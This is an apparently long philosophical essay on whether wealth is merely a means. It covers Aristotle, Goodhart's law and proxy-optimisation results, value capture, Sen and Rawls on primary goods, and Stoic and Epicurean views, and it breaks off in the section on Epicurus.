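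In chapter 7 Aristotle gives two marks by which we can recognise the good. One is completeness ("final" in F. H. Peters's translation). An end we choose for itself is more complete than one we choose only for the sake of something else, and the most complete end is one we choose for itself and never for the sake of anything else.

| | Do we choose it for itself? | Do we choose it for something else? |
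|---|---|---|
| Wealth, flutes and other instruments | No | Yes |
| Honour, pleasure, reason and virtue | Yes | Yes, for the sake of happiness |
| Happiness | Yes | No |

For Aristotle, we can choose virtue both for itself and for the sake of happiness. Vlastos compares this to loving the slow movement of a Beethoven symphony. If the rest had been lost, he would play the movement for its own sake. Since he has the whole symphony, he plays the movement both for itself and as part of the whole. Virtue is part of happiness in something like this way, while money is more like the concert ticket, which we want only so that we can hear the music.

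Wealth would fail this test even if the miser were right that coins are worth choosing for themselves. Aristotle would then class money with honour and pleasure, because people also choose it for the sake of other things. We can always ask why someone wants to be rich, but Vlastos quotes a remark from Plato's *Symposium* that there is no longer any point in asking why someone wants to be happy.

The other mark of the good is self-sufficiency, meaning that by itself it makes life desirable and lacking in nothing. Aristotle is thinking of the life of someone with parents, children, friends and fellow citizens. Wealth doesn't make such a life complete. Croesus still had all his treasure when his son died. Aristotle adds that happiness can't be counted as one good among others, because then adding even the smallest good would make it more desirable. Being rich and healthy is better than being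 only rich, so wealth is not the good.

The test of self-sufficiency generalizes Solon's point about the parts of happiness, and explains why Croesus was wrong even if his mistake was to take a part for the whole. But health isn't self-sufficient either, so failing this test doesn't show that a thing is only a means.

A rich man can still lack something money can't buy, such as the return of a dead son, though a defender of wealth might say that he lacks nothing because he can buy whatever is missing. Even when he can buy what he needs, the things he buys complete his life, and the money is valuable because it buys them.

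### The lyre

Aristotle also objects that wealth is the wrong kind of thing to be happiness. He argues that the human good lies in doing well what is distinctive of human beings, which is to live and act by reason. Happiness is therefore an activity, whereas wealth is something a person has. He compares this to the Olympic games, where people must compete to win the crown, however strong or good-looking they are.

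Hirji (2020), in *External Goods and the Complete Exercise of Virtue in Aristotle's Nicomachean Ethics*, translates a passage from book 7, chapter 13 of the *Politics* in which Aristotle explains why people think that external goods cause happiness. A good man would make noble use even of poverty and disease, Aristotle writes, but happiness lies in the opposite conditions. People therefore credit the external goods, as if explaining a brilliant performance on the lyre by the instrument and not by the player's skill.

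The player needs a lyre, and probably sounds better on a good one. A listener who noticed that every fine performance involved a lyre would be right, but he would be wrong to think that the lyre explained why this performance was better than a beginner's on the same instrument. Someone who notices that happy people tend to have enough money might make the same mistake and conclude that the money is what makes their lives good.

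The comparison with playing the lyre persuades only people who already think that living well is an activity. Someone who thinks that happiness is having things would say that it is more like owning a fine lyre than playing one. To answer this, Aristotle would have to rely on his argument about what is distinctive of human beings, which many later philosophers have rejected.

### Do all purposes lead to one end?

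In chapter 2 of the *Ethics*, Aristotle supposes that we want some end for itself and everything else for its sake. He adds that we do not choose everything for the sake of something further, because then our purposes would go on for ever and desire would be empty. If both claims are true, he says, that end is the good.

Many readers have taken Aristotle's remark about purposes going on for ever as an attempt to prove that a single end exists. That proof would fail, because even if every chain of purposes ends somewhere, they need not all end in the same place. A man may save for his daughter's schooling and practise the flute for love of music, with no further purpose connecting the two. Vranas (2005), in *Aristotle on the Best Good*, lists Elizabeth Anscombe, Peter Geach and J. L. Ackrill among the philosophers who have accused Aristotle of this fallacy.

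Others reply that Aristotle only supposes that there is a single end and isn't trying to prove it. But then, as Ackrill objected, the remark about going on for ever seems to have no purpose. Vranas develops a solution that Wedin proposed in 1981. He writes Pxy for "we pursue x because of y" and finds two suppositions in the sentence:

(A) There is an end because of which we pursue every end: ∃x∀y Pyx

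(B) There is an end that we do not pursue because of any other end: ∃x∀y(y ≠ x → ¬Pxy)

Let *a* be an end because of which we pursue every end. We then pursue every other end because of *a*, so only *a* could satisfy B. Since some end must satisfy B, *a* does. There can't be another end, *b*, because of which we pursue everything, since we would then pursue *a* because of *b*. A and B together therefore imply that there is exactly one end for whose sake we want everything and which we want for the sake of nothing else. On this reading, Aristotle needs both suppositions, and his conclusion follows from them.

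Vranas points out that a smaller problem remains. Aristotle says that if B were false, our purposes would go on for ever, but they could instead go in a circle, as they do for the man who saves in order to invest and invests in order to save. In *Revisiting the Boy-and-Girl Fallacy at Nicomachean Ethics I 2* (2021), Zingano defends Aristotle differently, based on how one manuscript words the conclusion.

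The case against wealth doesn't depend on any of this. It requires only that we pursue wealth because of something else and not because of itself. The first point means wealth can't be the end that B describes. The second means it can't be the end that A describes, since A covers every end, including the one for whose sake we pursue the rest. Even if a woman has five unconnected final ends and money serves all five, she has no reason to count money as a sixth.

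In chapter 7, Aristotle allows that there may be more than one final end, and says that the good will then be the most final of them. *The Alleged Fallacy in Nicomachean Ethics I.2*, a conference paper, reads him as picturing several branching trees of purposes, each with its own highest good at the top.

A similar dispute concerns the closing part of the *Ethics*, where Aristotle seems to identify the highest good with contemplation. Hirji argues in *How Virtuous Actions are a Means to Contemplation* that just or generous acts help bring about the peace and leisure that contemplation needs, while acting virtuously is also an end in itself. The alternative is that such acts have value only because they lead to contemplation, since everything else is for its sake. Aristotle doesn't treat wealth as an end in itself, so its place in his scheme doesn't depend on who is right.

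### Is "merely useful" an assumption?

Much of this rests on the claim that wealth is merely useful, which Aristotle hardly argues for. He calls the claim evident in chapter 5 and uses wealth as an example of a means in chapter 7. In chapter 1 he says that wealth is the end of household management, as health is the end of medicine. This is consistent with wealth being merely useful, because what one person aims at can be a means for someone else. For example, a bridle-maker aims to produce a bridle, which a rider wants for riding.

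In Chapter 6, Aristotle says that the things good in themselves are those we pursue even apart from their consequences, such as wisdom, sight, and certain pleasures and honours. This could serve as a test of whether wealth is good in itself, but he leaves wealth off the list without explaining why. If he means that nobody pursues wealth apart from its consequences, he is wrong, since misers do. He may mean instead that nobody has good reason to, but he would need to argue for that.

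Aristotle would probably not think he had to give the miser an argument. He holds that ethics must start from what we already know, and that a person with a good upbringing either has the right starting points or will easily accept them. He quotes the poet Hesiod, who calls a man useless if he neither understands for himself nor listens to others. This may be a sensible way to teach people who already agree with him about money, but it gives nobody else a reason to agree.

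In book 7, chapter 1 of the *Politics*, Aristotle adds that external goods are worth choosing for the sake of the soul, and never the other way round. He appeals to experience, saying that people acquire and keep external goods through virtue, not virtue through external goods. He also claims, without evidence, that happiness is more common among people with good characters and moderate property than among those who have more than they can use but lack character. Even if this is true, it shows that more money doesn't reliably make people happier, which is compatible with wanting some money for its own sake. He also argues that wealth, like any instrument, has a limit.

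The best support for Aristotle's phrase "merely useful" is still the imagined fortune that does nothing for its owner. Most people see no value in it, which gives them a reason to think that money is good only for what it does. But this is a judgement about one case, and someone who does see value in such a fortune has not contradicted himself. John Stuart Mill later argued that people can come to want money as part of their happiness, which Aristotle's phrase rules out.

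The miser has more trouble answering the argument from self-sufficiency. Even if he is right to love his coins for themselves, he can't plausibly say that a life with coins but no health, friends or food would lack nothing. Aristotle therefore has a strong argument that wealth is not the good, but his claim that wealth is not a final good at all rests mainly on a judgement he expects his readers to share.

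### Why a happy person still needs money

In chapter 8 of the *Ethics*, Aristotle says that happiness needs external goods as well, because it is impossible, or at least not easy, to act nobly without resources. We use friends, wealth and political influence like tools to do many things. Lacking certain other things, such as good children, good birth and good looks, spoils happiness. In chapter 9 he says that some goods are necessary conditions of happiness and others are useful instruments.

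Aristotle can hold that happiness requires some wealth and still deny that wealth is the good, because a thing can be necessary for an activity without being the point of it, as the lyre is for the player. This also fits the claim that happiness lacks nothing. Someone who is living and acting well already has the money this takes, so her life doesn't lack money in the way a rich invalid's life lacks health. But calling something a tool doesn't prove that it is only a tool, since Aristotle's list of tools includes friends, whom people also love for themselves.

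It is harder to explain why a good person should need resources to act well. As Hirji notes, we might expect virtue to show most clearly in hardship. John Cooper answers that external goods provide the normal circumstances for exercising the virtues. An unattractive man, for example, has fewer sexual opportunities and so fewer occasions to show self-control. Hirji objects that bad luck can provide more occasions for virtue, as when a political prisoner shows courage under torture. She also thinks Cooper wrongly explains why losing his son Hector is bad for Priam. In her view, the loss is bad for him partly because Hector was valuable in himself, and not just because they can no longer do things together.

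Hirji's own explanation draws on the chapter of the *Politics* that contains the lyre. Aristotle says there that a just punishment comes from virtue but is noble only because it is necessary, since it would be better if nobody needed punishing. Other actions produce something good and are noble without qualification. Hirji takes happiness to consist of actions that aim at something good without qualification, and thinks that people who lack external goods must often settle for avoiding something worse. She compares them to the captain in the *Ethics* who throws his cargo overboard in a storm. He is right to do so only because he and his crew would otherwise drown.

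Poverty forces choices like this on people. A mother who sells her bed to buy medicine for her child is acting well, but with more money she could have kept the bed and spent her efforts on something she wanted to do. This also shows roughly how much wealth a happy person needs. In the *Politics*, Aristotle says the best life is a life of virtue with enough external goods for good actions, so the amount depends on what the person has to do.

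## How does this differ from mistaking a measure for its target?

A rich man who has forgotten what his money is for resembles a school that chases test scores and neglects education, a case of Goodhart's law. Both pursue one thing and lose another that matters more. But when a school drills its pupils for the test, scores may rise while learning doesn't, so the scores no longer show how much the pupils have learned. The rich man's money would still buy as much as it ever did, and his mistake is to want it for itself.

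The two mistakes therefore need different remedies. The school can look for a better test, but counting his coins more accurately would not help the miser.

### Goodhart's law

In the early 1970s, central banks in several countries wanted to reduce inflation but could not control it directly, so they set targets for the amount of money in the economy. Each country chose the measure of money that had kept the steadiest relationship with incomes, and therefore with inflation. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. The British economist Charles Goodhart noticed that the breakdown seemed worst for the measures that countries had chosen as targets. At a conference in Sydney that year, he remarked that an observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for ...".

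Goodhart tells this story in an encyclopedia entry reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018). He meant the remark as a joke and based it on a few observations, with no deeper theory. But he offers two reasons why it so often holds. People change their behaviour once they have a reason to meet a target. The authorities who set the target also like to report success, so they may ignore manipulation they notice in the figures.

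The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave Goodhart's law its familiar wording in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Her paper, *'Improving ratings'*, was about the growing scrutiny of British universities. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) credit Keith Hoskin with reformulating Goodhart's remark in 1996, and Strathern with making it popular.

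Neither wording mentions anyone coming to want the measure for its own sake. The central banks' targets failed even though the banks cared about inflation throughout.

### Four ways a proxy can fail

A proxy is something people measure or pursue in place of a target that is harder to measure or pursue. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, distinguish four ways in which pursuing a proxy can break its connection with the target. Garrabrant had already illustrated them with basketball in a post called *Goodhart Taxonomy*:

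- Regressional: choosing the cases with the highest proxy also selects for error, meaning the difference between the proxy and the target. Height helps in basketball, but a random seven-foot man in his twenties would probably not be as good as the best player, who is only 6′3″.
- Extremal: a proxy that tracks the target in ordinary cases may not do so in extreme ones. Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8′11″, needed leg braces to walk.
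- Causal: if the proxy doesn't cause the target, changing the proxy may leave the target as it was. Someone who wants to be taller might notice that good basketball players are tall, and take up basketball.
- Adversarial: people with aims of their own learn which proxy you use and manipulate it. Players who hope to turn professional might lie about their height.

The Lydian kings also manipulated a proxy when they put their trusted stamp on electrum coins that were short of gold.

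Regressional failure is the mildest of the four and the hardest to avoid, since almost every proxy contains some error. Majka and El-Mhamdi work out how much it matters when the target and the error both follow a bell-shaped distribution. If the two are independent, then among cases that score above a very high mark *m*, the average value of the target is roughly

m × Var(target) / (Var(target) + Var(error))

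where Var, the variance, is a measure of how much something varies. Suppose an employer gives applicants a test, and the variance of their ability is twice the variance of the error. Applicants who score above a very high mark will then have an average ability about two-thirds as far above the ordinary as that mark. The employer will be disappointed if she takes the scores literally, but she still does better by choosing people with higher scores.

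But among the applicants she selects, the correlation between score and ability falls towards zero as she raises the mark. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this the "benign" form of Goodhart's law, because the measure becomes less accurate while the target keeps improving. In the "strong" form, pursuing the proxy drives the target to its minimum. In their example of this, very large errors are much more common than very large values of the target, and tend to occur where the target is small. Goodhart's law therefore doesn't imply that pursuing a proxy always does harm.

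### Signs, parts and causes

Someone who wants a comfortable room might pay attention to the thermometer, the warmth or the heater. The thermometer reading is a sign of how warm the room is. Warmth is part of the room's comfort, along with light and quiet. The heater is a cause of the warmth, just as medicine can be a cause of health and money can be a cause of many things people want.

We can distinguish a sign from a cause by changing it directly and seeing whether the target changes. Holding a lighted match near the thermometer raises the reading without warming the room, while turning up the heater does warm the room. A part of the target doesn't need to cause anything further. Warmth is part of comfort, so a warmer room is already more comfortable, provided it was too cold before and nothing else has got worse.

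Governments can make the mistake of changing a sign of something rather than the thing itself. Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart’s Law?*, imagines that the number of births rises and falls with the number of wedding rings sold a year or so earlier. The two would be correlated because couples buy rings when they are about to marry, and many then have children. A government that wanted fewer births might therefore restrict the sale of rings. But people can marry without a ring and have children without marrying, so the policy would probably fail.

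A sign can still be useful for choosing between things that already exist. If you read the thermometers in five rooms and sit in the room with the highest reading, you will be warm. *Goodhart Taxonomy* makes the same point about causal failures in general, which disappear when people select cases where the proxy is already high instead of raising it.

Increasing a cause does help the target, but only within limits. Once a patient has had enough medicine, more won't help and may harm her. Pursuing a cause can also do more harm than its effects do good, as when a man takes a second job to pay for holidays and then has no time to go on them. And most causes have to be used to have any effect. Pills left in the cupboard don't cure anyone, and the woman who has saved for sixty years is still cold, although her money would buy plenty of fuel.

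| | Example | What happens if you increase it directly | How people go wrong in pursuing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign | A thermometer reading | The target stays as it was | They change the sign and neglect the target |
| Part | Warmth in a comfortable room | The whole improves, if nothing else gets worse | They give up too much of the other parts |
| Cause | A heater, medicine or money | The target improves, up to a point | They get more than they need, pay too much for it or never use it |

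Several of these things can happen at once. Thomas and Uminsky (2020), in *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI*, describe what English hospitals did in the 2000s to meet targets for emergency department waiting times. Some cancelled scheduled operations to move staff to the emergency department. This may well have shortened waits there, but it gave up one part of good care for another. Some left patients queuing in ambulances outside, which improved the figures without getting anyone to a doctor sooner. Official figures showed that hospitals saw 90 per cent of patients within four hours, but when researchers surveyed patients, only 69 per cent said they had been seen in that time.

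The same thing can be a sign of one good and a cause of another. A high exam mark is a sign that a student has learned something, and it may also get her into university. If her teacher secretly raises the mark, she learns nothing from it, but she may still get in. To classify the mark, we have to know whether she wanted it as a sign of learning or as a way into university.

### Money and honour

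The contrast between signs and causes helps explain why wealth and fame fall short of happiness for different reasons. Leah Libresco discusses both in *Using Goodhart’s Law to Find Happiness*, an article on Patheos that she wrote after attending a class on happiness taught by Dominican friars at her parish. She already thought of money and power as instrumental goods, which people want so they can get something else or protect something they have. We should therefore look at what people want the money for to find out what makes them happy.

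Libresco had thought that fame and honour were an unstable source of happiness because they depend on other people. The friar gave a different answer, which reminded her of Goodhart's law. We value honour because it indicates that we are honourable, but we want to be honourable. Libresco therefore calls fame and honour "Goodhart goods". She gives up her own explanation because it would also apply to grace, which she, as a Catholic, believes is not under our control either.

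A medal and a forged banknote show the difference. A man who buys a bravery medal in a junk shop and wears it is no braver than before. But if he pays for dinner with a forged banknote and nobody notices, the dinner is as good as any other. The banknote caused someone to bring him food. The medal could only be evidence of his bravery, and he knows he didn't earn it.

Libresco's classification is a little too neat. Fame is also a means, since a famous novelist sells more books. Money can also be a sign. A banker might want the largest bonus in the office, with no plans for spending it, because he thinks it will prove that he is the best at his job. If he found out that his father had secretly arranged the bonus, he would be disappointed despite having the money, which would show that he had wanted the bonus as a sign. A miser is a counterexample to her claim that people want money only for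 the sake of something else.

Aristotle draws a similar line in book 1, chapter 5 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, where he denies that either wealth or honour is the good. He rejects wealth because it is merely useful, but honour for two other reasons. First, honour depends more on the people who give it than on the person who receives it, whereas we expect the good to belong to its owner and to be hard to take away. This resembles the explanation that Libresco brought to the class. Second, people seem to pursue honour to be assured of their own merit. They want it for their virtue, and from people who have good judgement and know them, so by their own standards virtue is better than honour.

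This is close to the friar's answer, but Aristotle doesn't think honour is only a sign. Two chapters later he says we would choose honour even if nothing came of it. He also doesn't think virtue is the good, since a man could be virtuous and spend his whole life asleep.

His point about assurance is also a claim about why people want honour, and it may be true of only some people. Suppose a soldier gets a medal because a clerk confused his name with another man's. If he wanted to be assured of his courage, the medal is worthless to him once he learns of the error. If he is still delighted with it, he wants the honour for itself or for what it will bring him.

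### Pursuing a part of what matters

People can also go wrong by pursuing something that really is good for its own sake. Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, gives a simple example with two goods, happiness and beauty. Call the amount of happiness *x* and the amount of beauty *y*. The value of the world is x + y, neither amount can fall below zero, and limited resources mean that

2^x + 2^y ≤ 20

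Each extra unit of happiness therefore uses up twice as much as the one before, and the same is true of beauty.

The best plan is to share the resources equally. Then 2^x and 2^y are both 10, which makes *x* and *y* about 3.32 each and the total about 6.64. If beauty is hard to measure and the planners therefore maximise happiness alone, they let beauty fall to zero, where 2^y is 1. That leaves 19 for happiness, so *x* and the total are both about 4.25.

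Maximising the wrong thing can be better or worse than doing nothing, depending on where the planners started. If they started with 3 units of each good, they have lowered the total from 6 to 4.25. If they started with 2 units of each, they have raised it from 4 to 4.25, even though they destroyed all the beauty.

The planners might not notice the harm at first. Starting from 3 units of each, they could take the following route:

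| Step | Happiness | Beauty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Spend the unused resources on happiness | 3.58 | 3 | 6.58 |
| Give up one unit of beauty | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Give up another | 4.17 | 1 | 5.17 |
| Give up the last | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

The total rises at first because the planners are using resources that nobody needed for beauty. After that, each gain in happiness is worth less than the beauty lost to produce it. By the end, they are giving up a unit of beauty for less than a tenth of a unit of happiness, and their own measure is still rising.

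Neth builds on a general result by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell. They proved that if people keep maximising a proxy until they settle on the best available score, everything the proxy leaves out will fall to its lowest possible level. If anything left out were still above that level, people could give up a little of it and use the resources to raise the score. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that every good uses up resources that could have gone to the others, and their result doesn't show how long the decline will take.

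The result doesn't show that maximising a proxy always does harm, since the planners who started with 2 units of each good ended up better off. Neth therefore adds the condition that the world now has more than the minimum of some neglected good, and that every possible state with the minimum of that good is worse than the present one. A world with 3 units each of happiness and beauty meets this condition, because the best world without beauty is worth only 4.25.

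If happiness is good for its own sake, the planners are right to want it for its own sake. Their mistake is to want nothing else. They take a part for the whole, as Arieti thought Croesus did. Someone would need to remind them about beauty, but it would be wrong to tell them that happiness is only a means.

Money isn't part of the sum x + y, because it is worth having only for the happiness and beauty it can buy. Neth's model can also cover this kind of proxy. In his example, only one feature of the world matters, and people maximise a different one, which drives the feature that matters to its minimum. Someone who maximised his unspent savings would be in this position, because each pound he kept would be one he hadn't spent on anything good. The planners, by contrast, still end up with a lot of happiness.

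### Value capture

A person can also adopt a measure as one of their own values. In *Value Capture*, Nguyen (2024) describes a relative's holiday in Europe with two friends who wore Fitbits to count their steps. The friends refused to go to the opera because it involved too little walking, and they cancelled dinners when they had not met their daily step goals. Nguyen guesses that they never consciously decided that steps mattered more than art or friendship.

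Nguyen calls this value capture, and it has three elements. Someone has rich and subtle values, or is still working out what they value. Something in their surroundings, often an institution, presents them with an explicit and usually simplified version of a value. They then let that version dominate their reasoning without adapting it to themselves. This counts as value capture whether or not they agreed to it. But it isn't value capture if a friend teaches you what she loves about jazz and you go on to love it in your own way.

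In wholesale capture, people change their view of what they value. For example, someone who chose a career because she enjoyed the work may now care only about the money. In what Nguyen calls application capture, people describe their values as before but apply them differently. An academic may still say that he cares about truth and understanding, but judge an article's success by how many people have cited it and start to write more articles like the ones that did well.

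A person can use a measure without undergoing value capture. Suppose a woman wants to feel less clumsy and more at home in her body. She buys a Fitbit and aims for a number of steps each day, because that is easier to act on. After a few months she asks whether she feels better. If not, she tries something else. Nguyen calls this the controlled use of a proxy, because the woman still judges the step count by what she originally wanted.

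It can be hard to tell from people's behaviour whether a measure has captured their values. Nguyen discusses a study by the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder of *US News and World Report*'s rankings of American law schools. Schools that slipped in the rankings lost donations and applicants, so their administrators had to pursue a higher rank even if their own values had not changed. Some students also had a practical reason to care about rank, because employers do. But most students seemed to care about the rankings directly, and took it for granted that they should go to the highest-ranked school that would admit them.

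The woman who now cares only about her salary has both undergone value capture and treated a means as an end, but either can happen without the other. The woman in the cold house made her own rule about saving half of what she earned, rather than getting it ready-made from outside. Her case is otherwise much like application capture, since she still says that money is for spending but the rule decides what she does. A student might adopt an official list of what a good education includes and never ask what it leaves out. If everything on the list is worth learning for its own sake, this is value capture, but the student has mistaken a part for the whole rather than a means for an end.

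Value capture doesn't require a failure of the kind Goodhart described either. John and Shelley's Fitbits may have counted their steps perfectly, and both may have been fitter than ever. Nguyen's objection is that values suit us better when we adjust them in light of our own experience. When he took up rock climbing, he tried to work his way up the standard scale of difficulty, and it made him miserable. He was much happier once he started looking for elegant climbs and doing them with as much control as he could. A more accurate scale of difficulty would not have helped him. He also doubts that institutions could solve the problem by choosing better measures, because an institution can use a measure on a large scale only if it is the same for everyone.

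Neth offers another explanation, that value capture is often bad because people who maximise a proxy will eventually lose more than they gain. This explanation applies only to people who push the proxy far enough. Nguyen's also covers a climber who pursues the standard scale moderately and never enjoys it. But Nguyen accepts that value capture may do more good than harm. Some people buy a Fitbit because they know the numbers will get them to walk more.

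### What kind of mistake did Croesus make?

Croesus could have connected his gold with happiness in several ways, and Herodotus doesn't tell us which one he had in mind. He may have taken it as a sign that his life was going well, perhaps because he thought the gods gave riches to the men they favoured. He would then have been relying on a correlation, and Solon could reply that plenty of very rich men are unlucky. Or he may have thought that gold would bring him everything else he needed. That would be a mistake about what gold can do, and he could make it while wanting gold only as a means. He treated a means as an end only if he thought that having the gold was itself what made his life happy.

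Solon might have settled the matter by asking Croesus two questions, though Croesus might not have known the answers. Would he mind if half his treasure were gilded lead that everyone would always accept as gold? If he wanted gold only for what it could buy, he would have no reason to mind. Would he mind learning that the treasure had come to him through a clerk's error? A man who took it as a sign of divine favour might be very worried, while one who simply loved gold would be as content as before.

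### Sen and Rawls on primary goods

A philosopher can know that something is a means and still be accused of treating it as an end. In *Equality of What?*, Sen (1979) accused the political philosopher John Rawls of this. Rawls held that in judging whether a society is just, we should compare people's shares of what he called primary goods. The New York Review of Books lists incomes, wealth, opportunities and the social bases of self-respect among them. Rawls chose these goods because they are useful to people with very different plans of life.

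Sen found an element of "fetishism" in this. He argued that how well off people are depends on the relation between them and their goods, and that Rawls looked only at the goods. Suppose two women have the same income, but one can't walk and has to spend much of hers on getting about. By Rawls's standard they may be equally well off, although one can do far less with her money. Sen proposed looking instead at what people can do, such as move around, feed themselves properly and take part in community life.

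Sen didn't think we should compare how satisfied people are either. A disabled woman with a cheerful temperament may be as content as anyone else, but he thought this was no reason to deny her help.

The charge against Rawls must be that applying his theory means acting as if primary goods were what mattered, because we would compare people's shares of them without considering what each person can do with them. He can't be charged with a false belief about income, since he never believed it was good in itself. His case is a little like application capture, except that he chose his measure himself and defended it.

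Rawls replied in part that primary goods are what citizens need to act on a sense of justice and to form and pursue their own idea of a good life, and are not meant to measure how well a person's life is going. He therefore did have a relation between people and goods in mind. He also argued that justice needs a public measure that citizens can accept and check even though they disagree deeply about how to live. Finding out what someone earns is fairly easy, certainly much easier than finding out everything she is able to do. Rawls also worried that a list of valuable abilities would rest on one particular view of the good life. Sen later answered that people can value the freedom to live in various ways without agreeing on which way is best.

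An example that Nguyen takes from the historian Theodore Porter fits this dispute well. People in England once measured land in hides. A hide was the amount of land needed to support an average family, so it was small in a fertile valley and large in poor country. A king who gave each of his soldiers a hide gave them all roughly the same living. If he gave them ten acres each, some would prosper and others would struggle. But large states prefer acres because an official from anywhere can measure them, while only people who know the local soil and weather can say how large a hide is.

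Rawls's primary goods are like acres, and he prefers them for much the same reason that the officials preferred acres. Sen wants something more like the hide, but he would also account for differences between families, since the hide accounts for differences in land but is based on an average family.

Rawls's argument gives a good reason to use primary goods as a proxy, but it doesn't show that they are a good one for people who need far more than others to do the same things. He initially set such cases aside by assuming that everyone's abilities fall within a normal range, which leaves out the people Sen was most concerned about. But a public measure can partly account for them. A government can pay extra to people whose doctors certify that they can't walk, without finding out how happy they are or deciding what makes a life good.

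## How did Stoic, Epicurean and Christian writers explain the mistake?

Aristotle thought it evident that wealth is merely useful, so it is puzzling that so many people treat it as more than that. The Stoics blamed a false judgement about what is good, while Epicurus blamed a false opinion about how much we need. Augustine blamed what people love. These writers also disagreed about the final good, so they sometimes disagreed about who was making a mistake.

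### Why the Stoics denied that wealth is a good

Zeno of Citium founded the Stoic school in Athens around 300 BC. He and his followers held that virtue is the only good and vice the only evil. They called everything else indifferent, including health and wealth, because a person can be happy without it. Diogenes Laertius, in *Vitae philosophorum* (1925, in R. D. Hicks's edition), reports two of their arguments. The first is that a good must always benefit and never injure, just as heat always warms and never cools. Wealth injures people as much as it benefits them, so it is not a good. The second is that nothing is good if people can use it both well and badly, which develops Socrates' point in the *Euthydemus*.

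Both arguments set a very high standard for calling something good. Most people would call a medicine good if it cured nine patients and harmed the tenth. The Roman Stoic Seneca, in *Letters to Lucilius*, calls such a thing an advantage, because it does more good than harm, whereas a good has no harm in it. This distinction saves the argument, but it also means that a Stoic who says wealth is not a good is denying less than he seems to, since he can still call wealth an advantage.

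In the same letter, the eighty-seventh, Seneca defends several other arguments against the Peripatetics, the followers of Aristotle. One is that wealth is not a good, because whatever is good makes people good, just as what is good in music makes someone a musician, and wealth makes nobody good. The Peripatetics reply that flutes and harps are good things in music but don't make anyone a musician. Seneca answers that instruments only help a musician perform, and that he has his art without them. Aristotle could accept this and still disagree about wealth, because he thought happiness was more like performing than like knowing how to perform.

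Another argument is that wealth can come to pimps and trainers of gladiators, and nothing that can come to such men is a good. The Peripatetics object that a bad man can also be a skilled doctor or ship's pilot. Seneca replies that medicine and navigation, unlike virtue, are not meant to make the soul great. His reply assumes that only what makes the soul great is good, which is close to what he was trying to prove.

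Seneca takes a better explanation from Posidonius, an earlier Stoic, who said that riches do no evil themselves but goad people into doing it. Posidonius added that they make their owners proud and look so much like a good that many people take them for one, which at least explains why the mistake is common. Diogenes Laertius says that Posidonius counted wealth among the goods, but Seneca quotes him arguing that it isn't one. In another letter, *On the Superficial Blessings*, Seneca also blames the poets, who give the Sun a golden chariot and call the best of all ages the Golden Age.

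### Preferred indifferents

Aristo, one of Zeno's pupils, concluded that if wealth is indifferent, it makes no difference whether someone is rich or poor. In Cicero's dialogue *De Finibus* (Loeb translation, 1931), the Roman politician Cato, speaking for the Stoics, objects that wisdom would then have no function, because there would be nothing to choose between.

Zeno's solution was to call some indifferent things "preferred". He took the word from royal courts, where people described ministers, but never the king, as promoted to honour. Virtue is like the king, and health and wealth are like the ministers. A preferred indifferent is therefore something we have reason to choose, although having it does not make us happier. Seneca's *On the Happy Life* compares a wise man's pleasure in riches to a sailor's pleasure in a favourable wind.

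The Stoics ranked the preferred things too. According to Diogenes Laertius, they preferred natural ability for its own sake, strength both for its own sake and for its results, and wealth only for the sake of something else.

Cato uses archery to explain how someone can pursue a thing without thinking it good. An archer's end is to do everything he can to aim straight. He chooses to hit the target, but hitting it is not his end, and a gust of wind that carries the arrow away does not make him a worse archer. A Stoic merchant could try to make a profit in the same spirit, and he would lose nothing good if a storm sank his ship and cargo.

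The Stoics could not easily have made an exception for health. Cato reports an argument by Diogenes of Babylon, a later head of the school, that wealth is essential to health and pleasure, so if either is a good, wealth must be too. Diogenes denied that wealth is essential to virtue. The Stoics therefore criticized more than mistaking a means for an end. In their view, a man who thinks his health is good in itself is as wrong as the miser, and so is a man who thinks money is a good because of what it buys.

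Chrysippus, the third head of the Stoic school, held that emotions are judgements and that avarice is the supposition that money is a good. This conflicts with the earlier suggestion that a miser might love his coins while knowing that they are good only for what they buy. Chrysippus would presumably reply that the miser does not really know this, even if he says he does. That may be true of some misers, but their love of coins cannot be the only evidence for it, because then no miser could count against the theory.

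### Is "preferred" only a new word for "good"?

Carneades, who led Plato's Academy in the second century BC, argued that the Stoics and Peripatetics disagreed only about words. Both schools would choose wealth over poverty when nothing else was at stake, and both would give it up rather than do wrong. The Peripatetics called wealth a lesser good and the Stoics called it preferred.

Cicero has Cato reply to Carneades that the schools disagree about happiness. If pain is an evil, a wise man cannot be happy on the rack, but the Stoics say that he can. The Peripatetics also think that having more bodily and external goods makes a person happier, which the Stoics deny. Cato rejects Solon's warning to Croesus, arguing that a good man can be called happy before he dies, and that if Croesus had ever been happy, he would have remained so up to the pyre.

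Cato is right that this is a real disagreement. If two women are equally wise but one is rich and the other poor, a Peripatetic can say that the rich woman is happier. A Stoic must say that they are equally happy, even though the poor woman would have good reason to change places if she could. It is hard to see what that reason could be if the change would not make her life better. The archer has a reason to aim at the target because archery consists of aiming at targets, but someone could ask why living well should include aiming at money.

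Replying in his own person, Cicero asks whether he will find it easier to despise money if he calls it "preferred" than if he calls it "good". His friend Marcus Piso used to ask the Stoics whether their new word reduced avarice. Piso thought it might make riches sound more important, since "preferred" suggests that they come before other things.

The joke is fair as a criticism of the word. But a merchant who believed the Stoic doctrine would react differently to losing his ship than a Peripatetic would, because he would think his happiness was unaffected, while the Peripatetic might reasonably think his own had suffered.

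### Epicurus on the limit of wealth

Epicurus, who taught in Athens at about the same time as Zeno, held that pleasure is the good. By pleasure he mainly meant freedom from bodily pain and mental distress. On this view even virtue is a means. Diogenes Laertius reports that Epicureans choose the virtues for the sake of pleasure, as people take medicine for health.

Epicurus therefore did not object to wanting money as a means, but he thought people were wrong about how much they need. The fifteenth of his *Principal Doctrines* is that natural wealth is limited and easy to get, while the riches that "groundless opinion" makes us want have no limit.

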